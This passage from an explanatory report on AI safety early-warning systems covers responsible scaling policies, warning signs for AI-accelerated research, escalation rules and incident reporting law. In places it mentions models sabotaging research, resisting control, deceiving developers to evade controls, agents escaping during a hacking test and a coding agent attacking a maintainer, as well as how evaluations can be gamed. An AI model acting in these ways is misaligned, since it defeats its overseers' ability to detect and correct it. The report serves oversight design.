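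A pause by one company alone increases the total risk only in the middle row. Nobody has measured which row is closest to reality, but Anthropic expects something like the middle one. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would also have credibly signaled that the company thought the danger was serious, and might have prompted others to act.

Anthropic's other reason is that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. Version 3.0 makes it easier to declare a crossing honestly, but mainly by requiring less of the company afterwards.

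Critics answer that a trigger isn't binding if the developer that set it can revise it whenever a model comes close. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". He argues that people had relied on Anthropic's promise when deciding whether to support the company or work there. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz also expects other developers to become less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

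Anthropic's defenders can reply that the promise was always conditional. The second version of the policy said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. But Mowshowitz thinks the new position is a much larger change, because Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first, in which case the added risk may not be small.

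The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company held to account for breaking its word. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic for announcing the change openly instead of quietly editing the rules just before a release. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals and assesses its own progress, with outside review of its risk reports required only in narrow circumstances.

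OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026, a small test of these arguments, shows that a leading company can stop important training for two weeks, and hold back its largest run for longer, without waiting for its rivals. However, OpenAI paused after its models had attacked another company, which put it under much more pressure than a threshold in a policy document would. The pause also didn't spread to other companies. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its own safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. By October, OpenAI was also asking for collective action in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which proposes that companies pace their work together while governments change the incentives and help monitor each company's work.

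## How could a warning set for a dangerous AI capability be built?

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their research AI now does. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that neither company has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits on the work. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress, but the company itself judges whether that threshold has been met.

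A complete warning set would give each sign a trigger level, a required action, a deadline and an owner. The example here is for a hypothetical company whose models have begun to speed up AI research. The example's numbers are illustrative unless a source is named.

### The decision and the path to harm

The company first names the decisions that a warning could change, which are whether to keep using its strongest model for research and whether to train a stronger one. The chief executive is responsible for deciding whether to pause but needs an outside reviewer's approval to resume. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for company policies, includes a similar check, requiring a third party to approve a company's safety argument before the company trains its leading model further.

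The company then defines what level of capability counts as dangerous. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, sets that level at AI that could triple the pace of a company's *software progress*, meaning improvements that get better AI from the same computing power. If the computing needed for a given result used to halve every 12 months, it would then halve every 4 months, falling to an eighth after a year. Forethought considers this acceleration especially risky because rivals can roughly count a company's chips but can't see its software improve.

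*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a speedup could end badly. In its scenario, which the paper presents as plausible but not as a forecast, one generation of models makes a company's research two to three times as fast, and the next makes it ten times as fast. The company fears a less careful rival, so it hands more of the work to the models and refuses its safety team's request to slow down. Staff no longer have time to check the models' ideas, and eventually they can't understand them.

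The path has five steps:

1. Models become able to do research tasks alone.
2. The company lets them do real research with less human approval.
3. Software progress speeds up.
4. Staff stop checking or understanding the results.
5. Dangerous abilities arrive, or a model sabotages the research, before protections are ready.

The fourth step may come earlier than this order suggests. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying he barely looks at raw code any more.

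### Choosing the signs

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that cover most of this path. Several are weak on their own. The number of human researchers should fall if AI replaces them, but it could rise first, because people become more valuable while some tasks still need them. Staff surveys rely on opinion, and developers have misjudged how much AI speeds up their own work. Counts of faulty AI-written work take a lot of effort to collect and arrive late.

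The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a way to rank candidates like these. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, ask forecasters how likely the danger is, how likely the sign is, and how likely the danger would be if the sign appeared. They use the answers to calculate how far the forecast should move, on average, once people know whether the sign appeared:

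value of a sign = P(sign) × D(forecast with it) + P(no sign) × D(forecast without it)

D(q) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Here p is the original forecast, q is the new one, and D measures the distance between them. McCaslin and colleagues then divide the sign's value by the value of learning for certain whether the danger will happen, which is the highest value any sign could have. The result is the share of the uncertainty that the sign should remove.

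Suppose the company's forecasters see a 20 per cent chance that AI will triple the pace of software progress within 18 months.

| Candidate sign (illustrative figures) | Chance of seeing it | Chance of danger if seen | Chance of danger if not | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software progress runs at double its old pace for six months | 25% | 60% | 7% | 30% |
| A model does half of a set of hard research tasks alone | 40% | 40% | 7% | 17% |
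| A model builds its own successor with no human help | 2% | 95% | 18% | 6% |
| The next model beats the last one on a coding test | 95% | 20.5% | 10.5% | 0.3% |

A model that built its own successor would be the most alarming sign in the table, but it ranks third because the company will probably never see it in time. Forecasters would learn almost nothing from the coding result because it is almost certain to occur. The calculation is a useful corrective because the experts McCaslin and colleagues interviewed tended to suggest dramatic but unlikely events.

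The institute tried the method on a much larger question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Interviews with 24 people produced 75 candidate questions, and eight forecasters with strong track records rated a selection. Questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. The best of them was whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money, but even its answer would remove only about 3.6 per cent of the uncertainty about extinction.

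There were so few raters that one enthusiast could lift a question to the top. The quick first screening was also unreliable, since a question picked at random from the low scorers came second among the 2030 questions when AI experts rated them. The scores also measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, which is only a substitute for diagnostic value measured on real cases.

Information value doesn't measure how early a sign appears. A sign that always appeared the day before the danger would score nearly 100 per cent but would be useless for a response that takes six months. The company therefore needs some signs that appear early in the path, even if later ones score higher.

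The company also has to remove signs that duplicate others. McCaslin and colleagues asked their forecasters about all 16 combinations of four signs to find out how much each one added to the others. If the company's forecast rises from 20 to 60 per cent when the pace doubles, and only to 61 per cent when staff also report feeling twice as productive, the staff survey adds almost nothing. The company then drops the survey and keeps one sign for each step of the path.

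### How early the alert must come

The sign for the first step is an ability test. Suppose the danger begins when a model can do half of a set of research tasks that would each take a skilled person 160 hours. The alert has to come early enough for the company to finish its response, even if a model passes the threshold the day after a test. The formula therefore allows for growth during both the test interval and the response:

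alert threshold = dangerous level ÷ 2^((test interval + response time) ÷ doubling time)

If tests run every 3 months and the response takes 6 months, the capability can grow for 9 months before the response is complete. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found on its largely software tasks, it grows by a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7, in that time. The alert would therefore be set at about 18 per cent of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of 7 months, the alert could be set at about 41 per cent.

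| Doubling time | Test interval | Response time | Alert threshold | If the danger is at 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 months | 6 months | 41% | 66 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 18% | 28 hours |
| 3.6 months | 1 month | 6 months | 26% | 42 hours |
| 3.6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 10% | 16 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3 months | 12 months | 6% | 9 hours |
| 1.8 months | 3 months | 6 months | 3% | 5 hours |

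METR's template requires a full set of tests at least every six months, or sooner if effective computing power has grown fourfold. At the current doubling time, testing every six months would lower the alert threshold to 16 hours. Public models already manage up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. If 160 hours really is the dangerous level, a company that needed a year to respond should have received its alert long ago.

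Six months may be too little time to put in place the safeguards Forethought wants: security that could keep out a well-resourced government, monitoring good enough to stop a misaligned model from corrupting its successors, and an outside body that must approve high-stakes decisions.

The formula assumes steady growth, but the danger in this example is that growth speeds up. Suppose the company sets its alert at 28 hours and the doubling time then halves to 1.8 months. The remaining 2.5 doublings would take 4.5 months. If 3 of those months pass between tests, the company has six weeks left for a response that takes six months. It could set the alert for the faster rate from the start, but the alert would then be at 5 hours, which public models passed some time ago.

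The company could instead promise not to train stronger models once the alert sounds. The ability should then stop growing, apart from gains that come from using existing models better. The margin would have to cover little more than the interval between tests, so the alert could be set at about 56 per cent of the dangerous level, or 90 hours. A company that refuses to pause needs a much earlier warning.

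Published frameworks seldom show this arithmetic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for relying on a "safety buffer" without stating its size or how it determines the timing of tests. Without those details, outsiders can't check whether the alert would come in time.

Forethought's warning sign for software progress is three years' worth of progress, at the 2020–23 rate, in 18 months. The long window reduces false alarms from brief spurts, but it can leave no time to respond. If the pace rises steadily from normal to triple over 18 months, its average over that period is exactly double, so the warning comes only when the pace has reached the dangerous level. Forethought allows a six-month window when AI is very probably the cause. In the same case, the six-month average reaches double after 12 months, which leaves 6 months to respond, or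 4 if the company measures every two months and last measured just before the average doubled. The example uses the shorter window despite the greater risk of false alarms, but its warning would still come too late without the ability test.

By METR's estimate, Anthropic may already be close to this threshold, although METR used a later baseline and did not measure software progress alone.

### Combining the signs

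The set has four signs that build up gradually, covering ability, human approval, pace and staff understanding. Suppose the signs are independent, and each appears in 70 per cent of cases when the danger is coming and in 10 per cent of cases when it isn't.

| Rule (illustrative) | Warns when the danger is coming | Warns when it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sign | 99% | 34% |
| At least two | 92% | 5% |
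| All four | 24% | 0.01% |

A review is much less disruptive than a pause, so the company can start a review after any single sign but requires two signs for a pause. The actual false alarm rate for two signs would be higher than 5 per cent, because one much stronger model could set off several signs together. Forethought would set a stricter rule, requiring a pause after either of its own two warning signs unless the protections were already in place.

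Staff understanding is the hardest of the four to measure. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of research and questions the people responsible for it. They must explain it without help from AI. They need to understand thoroughly how it works, but they don't have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, since the field often can't. If they fail, development of that piece stops until they have fixed the problem. After repeated failures, their unit loses permission to release anything.

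In the finished set, the doubled pace and the two-month interval come from Forethought, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Sign | Source | Threshold | Duty and deadline | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to do research alone | Outside evaluator's private tests, every 3 months | Half of a set of 28-hour research tasks | Start the six-month protection programme within 7 days | Head of safety |
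| Loss of human approval | List of actions models may take, monthly | A model may start a major training run without approval | Restore approval within 24 hours; review all permissions within 14 days | Head of research |
| Pace of software progress | Training records, every 2 months | Double the 2020–23 pace over six months | Find the cause within 14 days; start no larger training run before then | Chief scientist |
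| Staff understanding | Ten comprehension audits a month | Three failures | Stop the affected work at once; reassess all AI-led research within 14 days | Head of audit |
| Sabotage of research | Continuous monitoring | One credible alert | Suspend the model automatically; confirm or clear the alert within 24 hours | Head of security |
| Any two of the first four | The results above | Both reached within six months | Pause AI-led research and larger training runs within 48 hours | Chief executive |
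| Missing result | Reporting calendar | 7 days overdue | Treat the threshold as reached | Board |

Sabotage needs no second sign because it comes so late in the path. The automatic suspension resembles what Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls a circuit-breaker, a measure that takes effect automatically and can be reset quickly, like a halt in stock trading. He reserves circuit-breakers for accidents and recommends deliberate, authorised steps against an AI that is resisting control. Suspending one model for a day is mild enough to do before anyone knows whether the incident is an accident or an AI resisting control.

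The company also needs a schedule for recalibration. It recalculates the doubling time after each ability test, because an ability that doubles every 3.6 months more than triples in half a year. Every six months it reviews the whole set and replaces any test that nearly every model passes. It keeps 2020–23 as the baseline for pace, because a baseline that moved forward each year would gradually include the acceleration and make it harder to detect.

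A lowered threshold takes effect immediately, but the company needs the outside reviewer's consent to raise one and can't do so while any model is within one doubling of the old level. METR's template adds that a committee should approve changes at least two weeks beforehand and that the company should publish them with a record of earlier versions.

### Who must receive the warning

A company's managers can pause its research, but they can't protect other organisations or slow a rival. Governments therefore need the warning too, but it could easily fail to reach anyone who would act on it. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, worried employees don't know whom to contact. Even if a report reached a junior official, a senior one might dismiss it, because faster AI research doesn't sound like a threat to national security.

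Existing reporting deadlines wouldn't solve this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several. California requires a report within 24 hours of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027, and the European Union's voluntary code allows two days to report serious damage to critical infrastructure. But a company whose research has tripled in speed may have had no incident to report. The European code comes closest to covering this danger, because it asks developers to estimate when their models might pass the highest risk tier.

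*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write escalation procedures and rehearse them, and that governments consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers and track computing resources. Wasil and colleagues want US officials to interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps monthly, and government inspectors to work inside the companies as they do at nuclear plants. A hotline with trained staff would take urgent reports, and a new preparedness office would pass them to the president's security advisers.

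China's emergency law divides emergency management into four phases, and in September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI.

| Phase in China | Measures Zhang and colleagues propose for AI | Closest proposals by Wasil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Company policies with capability thresholds; direct channels to government | Written plans; drills; protection of models against theft |
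| Monitoring and early warning | Regular capability tests; monitoring for suspicious use | Interviews, resident inspectors and a hotline |
| Response and rescue | Suspend dangerous models; report to the authorities | Within 48 hours, halt development, secure the model and convene experts |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations without blame; revised policies | Revise plans after drills |

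The measures are similar, but China already has a national emergency plan that could include them. Its plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, while Wasil and colleagues found that US agencies still needed to decide who would do what. China's advantage is smaller for dangerous AI capabilities, because its AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security failures, and the guidelines do not require companies to test for catastrophic risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have published a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

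RAND has also rehearsed the last stage of a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played the most senior committee of the US National Security Council during an AI crisis. A warning about research speed would have to reach officials at that level before a crisis brought them together.

The example therefore requires the company to tell one named government office within 72 hours of reaching any threshold. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that reporting thresholds should be lower than the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. All the thresholds in the example are, except the one for sabotage, because harm may already have begun by the time that threshold is reached.

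### When the company holds the data

Nearly every number in the set comes from inside the company, which could delay or dispute an unwelcome result. Outsiders can estimate little of this data. Chan and colleagues suggest outsiders start with the number of researchers and how computing power is used, but neither measures whether models are doing the research well.

For the more sensitive measures, such as AI's part in major decisions, Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting, possibly as combined figures for the whole industry. Combined figures would protect trade secrets but could hide one company's high result. If four companies have speedups of 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 and 2.9, the average is 1.6, below the threshold of 2, even though one company has almost reached the dangerous level. The government office therefore needs each company's result.

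Disclosure may not need to include the evidence behind every result. A statement that a company has reached a threshold would reveal much less to competitors than the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, and an inspector with access to the records could confirm the statement. The rule on overdue results also keeps a company from benefiting from delay, much as nuclear plants treat a lost reading as a possible sign of danger. These measures still depend on the company's consent or on a law that compels it to cooperate. If a company falsifies its records, interviews and hotlines are the main protection.

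### Staying just below the line

A published threshold gives developers a level to stay under. If a company keeps its models' real research ability just below 28 hours, the warning set has worked, because the margin allows for growth from there. The problem arises if a company holds down only the measured score and not the ability itself.

The simplest way to avoid triggering the warning is to repeat the test until the model scores below the line. On a ten-task test, a model exactly at the threshold will complete fewer than five tasks 38 per cent of the time. A company that runs the test four times has an 85 per cent chance of getting at least one result below the line. The evaluator should therefore use many more tasks, fix the number of runs in advance and count every run. The evaluator should also keep the tasks private, so that nobody can train a model to fail them, and test the strongest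 system that staff use, including teams of agents.

Keeping the threshold itself secret would be a mistake, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had responded when a model reached it, and the company could move it without their noticing. METR's template has companies publish the scores below which they are confident a model is not dangerous.

A single expensive duty also makes gaming more tempting. If the company has no duties at 27 hours but must run a six-month programme at 28, it benefits greatly from a slightly lower score. The company could spread its duties across several scores, as a catastrophe bond can spread its payments, for example by testing monthly from 14 hours and choosing its security contractors at 20.

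Some researchers doubt that any precise line can work for this danger. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom objected that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract risk behind it. A model might speed up research enormously by choosing better experiments and still fail half of the 28-hour tasks. The company can partly allow for this by letting each owner, like a nuclear plant's emergency director, declare a threshold reached early but never dismiss a score that has passed it.

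## How can an AI warning set be tested before the event it warns of?

An AI company could give every warning sign a threshold, a deadline and an owner without knowing whether the set works. A flood agency can compare its past warnings with past floods, but AI has not yet caused the kind of catastrophe these sets are meant to prevent, so nobody can count how many they would catch or miss.

False alarms are easier to study than missed warnings, because the company can record how often warnings occur without a disaster following. But it is still hard to tell whether an alarm was false, because the response may have prevented the disaster or the danger may still be coming.

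### What ten successes would prove

Suppose researchers find ten past events that resemble the feared one, and the warning set would have caught all ten. If the set really misses a share m of such events, the chance of that perfect record is:

chance of ten hits = (1 − m)^10

If the miss rate were 26 per cent, the chance of a result this good would be about 5 per cent. The researchers can therefore rule out only miss rates above about 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

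| Past events, all caught | Highest miss rate that the record can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One miss among the ten would raise the limit from 26 to 39 per cent. These figures assume that the events are independent and that the future event will be like them. Ten successive models from one company have much in common, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated cases.

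### Substitutes for the real event

Researchers can test parts of a warning set without waiting for a disaster.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Back-testing on abilities AI already has | Whether the alert would have come in time | Whether the next ability will arrive in the same way |
| Tabletop exercises | Whether people can apply the rules and reach one another | Whether the signs really come before the danger |
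| Planted test cases | How often testers find a known danger | Whether they would find a danger nobody thought of planting |
| Agreement between independent raters | Whether the rules mean the same thing to different people | Whether the answer they agree on is right |

Back-testing uses an ability that AI models already have as a stand-in for the feared event. In March 2025, frontier models could complete tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. Suppose a company had then chosen 16-hour tasks as its test event and set the alert at 4-hour tasks. If it expected task length to double every 7 months, it would have planned on 14 months' notice. At METR's more recent estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, it would have had about 7. The back-test would count the alert as a hit, but would also show that it gave only about half the expected notice.

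Researchers have to set the thresholds using evidence up to a certain date and test them only on later events. Otherwise they will repeat the mistake of Japan's volcano-warning agency, which fitted new thresholds for Mount Asama to the two eruptions it had missed. They also need to include AI abilities that forecasters expected but that didn't appear, because a test limited to abilities that did appear can't detect false alarms.

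In a tabletop exercise, staff receive reports about a fictional emergency one at a time and decide which thresholds have been reached and whom to call. A company might discover that nobody can pause its research when the chief executive is on a plane. Some scenarios should turn out to be harmless, because if every exercise ends in disaster, staff learn only to raise the alarm.

Researchers can test a warning set with planted cases, much as airports test scanners with dummy weapons. They train some models to have a dangerous skill that appears only under certain conditions, mix them with ordinary models, and give them all to testers who don't know which is which. The results give a hit rate and a false-positive rate. If the testers find 8 of 20 planted models, the hit rate is 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 19 to 64 per cent. Both rates apply only to artificial dangers.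 BioWatch had the same weakness, since its operators had to test it with harmless substitutes for anthrax.

Agreement between raters can look better than it is when most cases are routine. Suppose two assessors each escalate 10 of the same 100 incident reports. If they chose at random, they would still agree on about 82 reports, nearly all of them discards. If they actually agree on 86, they have escalated only three of the same reports. Statisticians correct for this with *Cohen's kappa*:

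kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is 0.22, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Correcting for chance would probably also reduce the 96 per cent agreement about travel and trade restrictions in the test of WHO's Annex 2 checklist.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried their own escalation rules on incidents that had already happened. They started with 27 possible considerations, taken from AI law and from fields such as health and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria:

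1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does the law exclude this kind of incident, such as military use?
3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal a model, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate immediately.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach Level 4 on a five-level scale?
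6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

An incident can have one of three outcomes: "escalate" if countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" if they should share information or offer support, and "discard" if no international response is needed. The researchers asked which criterion would have decided each case and what evidence was available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

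| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code for spying | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Grok users made sexual images of people without consent | Escalate | Severity, after grouping |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severity, after grouping |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns | Escalate | Pattern, spread and lasting harm |
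| A Russian-linked network planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and lasting harm |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed its database | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Wider risk without severe harm |
| Indian police stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military use |
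| OpenAI allegedly didn't report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause |

Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no response. The rules worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI had an identifiable role.

The two escalations based on severity are less certain than they appear in the table. Gomez and colleagues report that both incidents passed the severity test once they had grouped the individual cases, but that neither reached Level 4 in any single category of harm. Each scored Level 3 in several categories, and the rules include no method for combining those scores. Someone who applied the written rules strictly might have escalated three incidents instead of five.

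The order of the questions is a problem in the ricin case. Help with a weapon of mass destruction is an immediate trigger, but an assessor reaches that question only after deciding that AI was a cause, and investigators may need weeks to establish what a suspect asked a chatbot. Marking the case "unconfirmed, look again in seven days" would be safer than discarding it.

The stress test can't provide a hit rate, because no independent panel decided what the right answers were. The researchers chose the incidents, wrote the rules and applied them. They acknowledge that other assessors might reach different answers, and they want exercises with people from several organisations. The sample is also slightly smaller than it looks, since the two Russian cases share an entry in the AI Incident Database. The test does show where a rule is hard to apply, which is valuable to know before an emergency.

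### Reporting triggers in European and Californian law

Gomez and colleagues used the results to examine two laws as they stood in April 2026. They identified four design faults that could keep serious incidents from being escalated.

| Fault | European Union's AI Act | California's SB 53 | How another field avoids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for confirmed harm | Nearly all the triggers require harm | Theft of a model counts only if someone is hurt | Countries must report a single case of smallpox |
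| Judging each incident alone | No working rule for grouping | Catastrophic harm must come from "a single incident" | European financial firms group incidents with one root cause |
| Thresholds that are hard to use | "Serious harm" has no measurable level | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Financial firms have several moderate, numerical thresholds |
| Treating continuing harm as an event | Reports concern separate incidents | Reports concern separate incidents | Banks act when fraud losses exceed a set tolerance |

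#### Waiting for harm

A developer may know that someone has stolen its model but be unable to see what the thief does with it. Gomez and colleagues quote California's whistleblower protections, which count such a theft if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The definition that governs companies' reports, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), leaves out property damage, so the reporting trigger is even narrower than Gomez and colleagues suggest.

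In California, a developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours for imminent dangers, but only for events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. The theft of a dangerous model doesn't meet that definition if the thieves haven't yet hurt anyone.

One of California's reporting triggers doesn't require harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of that wording. Nobody appears to have been hurt, so the deception trigger is probably the only one that could apply. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so the exemption for tests designed to produce deception might not cover the escape. Lawyers could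 still dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI and how much they raised the risk of catastrophe.

The European definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of its vague terms. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, one aim of the reporting duty for high-risk systems is to detect risks early. A report filed after a death is a lagging indicator, but it can give other users of the same system early warning.

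The EU AI Act has two separate reporting duties. The more prominent one, *Article 73*, covers providers of high-risk systems and has little to do with frontier models. Its start date is 2 August 2026, but the main rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Until then, Article 73 probably has little practical effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

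Frontier developers have had a different duty since August 2025. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, obliges providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice accept firmer deadlines. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and public databases.

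The code partly corrects the problem of waiting for harm before requiring a report. BCLP's *The EU's general purpose AI code of practice* lists a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, which is not one of the four harms in the Act. A signatory would therefore probably have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face even if it caused no lasting damage.

#### Counting incidents one at a time

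Suppose criminals use the same AI model in 40 attacks, each causing $30 million of damage. The total is $1.2 billion, but no single attack comes near California's $1 billion threshold. The Grok images, which users made at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour, raise the same problem. An assessor who judged each image separately might never have assigned a high severity level.

The European Union's July amendments have since addressed that harm by banning AI systems that are intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or are likely to make them because they lack reasonable safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and doesn't depend on counting victims, but lawmakers could write it only because they already knew about the harm. A rule for grouping incidents could also reveal harms that nobody has yet thought of banning.

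#### Finding a threshold that people can use

Officials can easily apply California's numerical thresholds, but these leave out serious events of moderate size. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. The European terms could cover this breach, but a developer would have to decide under time pressure whether it counts as "serious".

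The European law on financial firms' computer failures sets numerical thresholds, including more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, and losses above €100,000. For AI terms that are hard to measure, Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest running walkthroughs to find the problems and agreeing on measurable substitutes before an incident occurs.

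#### Harm without a beginning

Some harms have no starting date, so Gomez and colleagues propose acting on an unusual change in their rate, severity or distribution. They cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of a serious mental health crisis. A warning triggered by the presence of such cases would always be active.

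With a tolerance, regulators would have to watch the number of people affected as well as the rate. If the number of users doubled while the rate stayed at 0.07 per cent, another 500,000 people would be affected. Somebody also has to decide whether the starting level is acceptable, and at present developers in effect make that choice. Companies don't yet use the same definitions of psychological harm, so nobody can combine their figures into a common baseline.

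Even if developers shared their data, it would still lack some cases. The Russian campaigns, for example, left no clear pattern in AI companies' own systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors uncovered them.

California will soon provide some evidence about how its triggers work. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual report on critical safety incidents as due on 1 January 2027. The annual report will contain only anonymous totals, so if the total is very low, readers won't be able to tell whether few serious incidents happened or few met the definition. A state department must also review the law's definitions of which models and companies it covers every year, but it isn't required to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

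### How testing effort changes the delay

Legal triggers are useful only if somebody detects the danger. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model mathematically how testing effort affects the chance and speed of detection. They place every danger on a single scale, for example from 0 to 10, and estimate an AI model's danger as the highest level that any test detects. They assume that tests never give a false alarm, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

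The *test sensitivity*, k, measures how thoroughly testers cover each part of the scale. If it is constant, then:

chance of missing the crossing = e^(−k × distance past the threshold)

Here e is about 2.72. With a sensitivity of 0.5, testers have a 61 per cent chance of missing a model one level past the threshold and a 37 per cent chance of missing one two levels past. With a sensitivity of 2, the chances are 14 and 2 per cent. If sensitivity varies along the scale, the calculation multiplies the length of each stretch by its own sensitivity, k, and adds the results.

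Bova and colleagues put the threshold at level 5 and let AI advance one level each period. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. In two of their cases, testers have few tests for dangers above level 6, so sensitivity above that level drops to 0.1.

| Sensitivity up to level 6 | Sensitivity above level 6 | Chance of never detecting the crossing by level 10 | Average delay when detected |
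|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Almost 0% | 0.5 periods |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 periods |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | Just under 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 periods |

The last row has a shorter average delay than the second, even though its testing is worse. The average includes only the crossings that testers detect, and they seldom detect one late because they run so few tests above level 6. The comparison of outbreak alarms in Western Australia had the same problem. An evaluator that publishes its average delay should also publish its miss rate.

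The other result is the *bias*, the average gap between the estimated danger and the true one:

bias = average estimate − true level

Under constant testing, the underestimate grows to about 1/k levels and then stays there. With a sensitivity (k) of 0.5, a model at level 5 would look on average like one just above level 3. If sensitivity drops at level 6, the underestimate starts growing again, and officials may mistake the drop in sensitivity for a slowdown in progress.

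If a company tests only around its models' estimated capability level, a sudden jump can put the next model beyond the range its good tests cover. If it tests only around the danger threshold, it won't see models approaching that threshold and may conclude that it has plenty of time. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the testing budget between the two. They also advise testers to state in advance what results they would expect if their current estimate is right and what they would expect if it is too low.

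In one model, repeating an old test on a stronger AI system adds no information, because the result stays the same. Only tests of newly reached levels can change the estimate. Real results vary more, but a company shouldn't count frequent runs of an old test as broad coverage.

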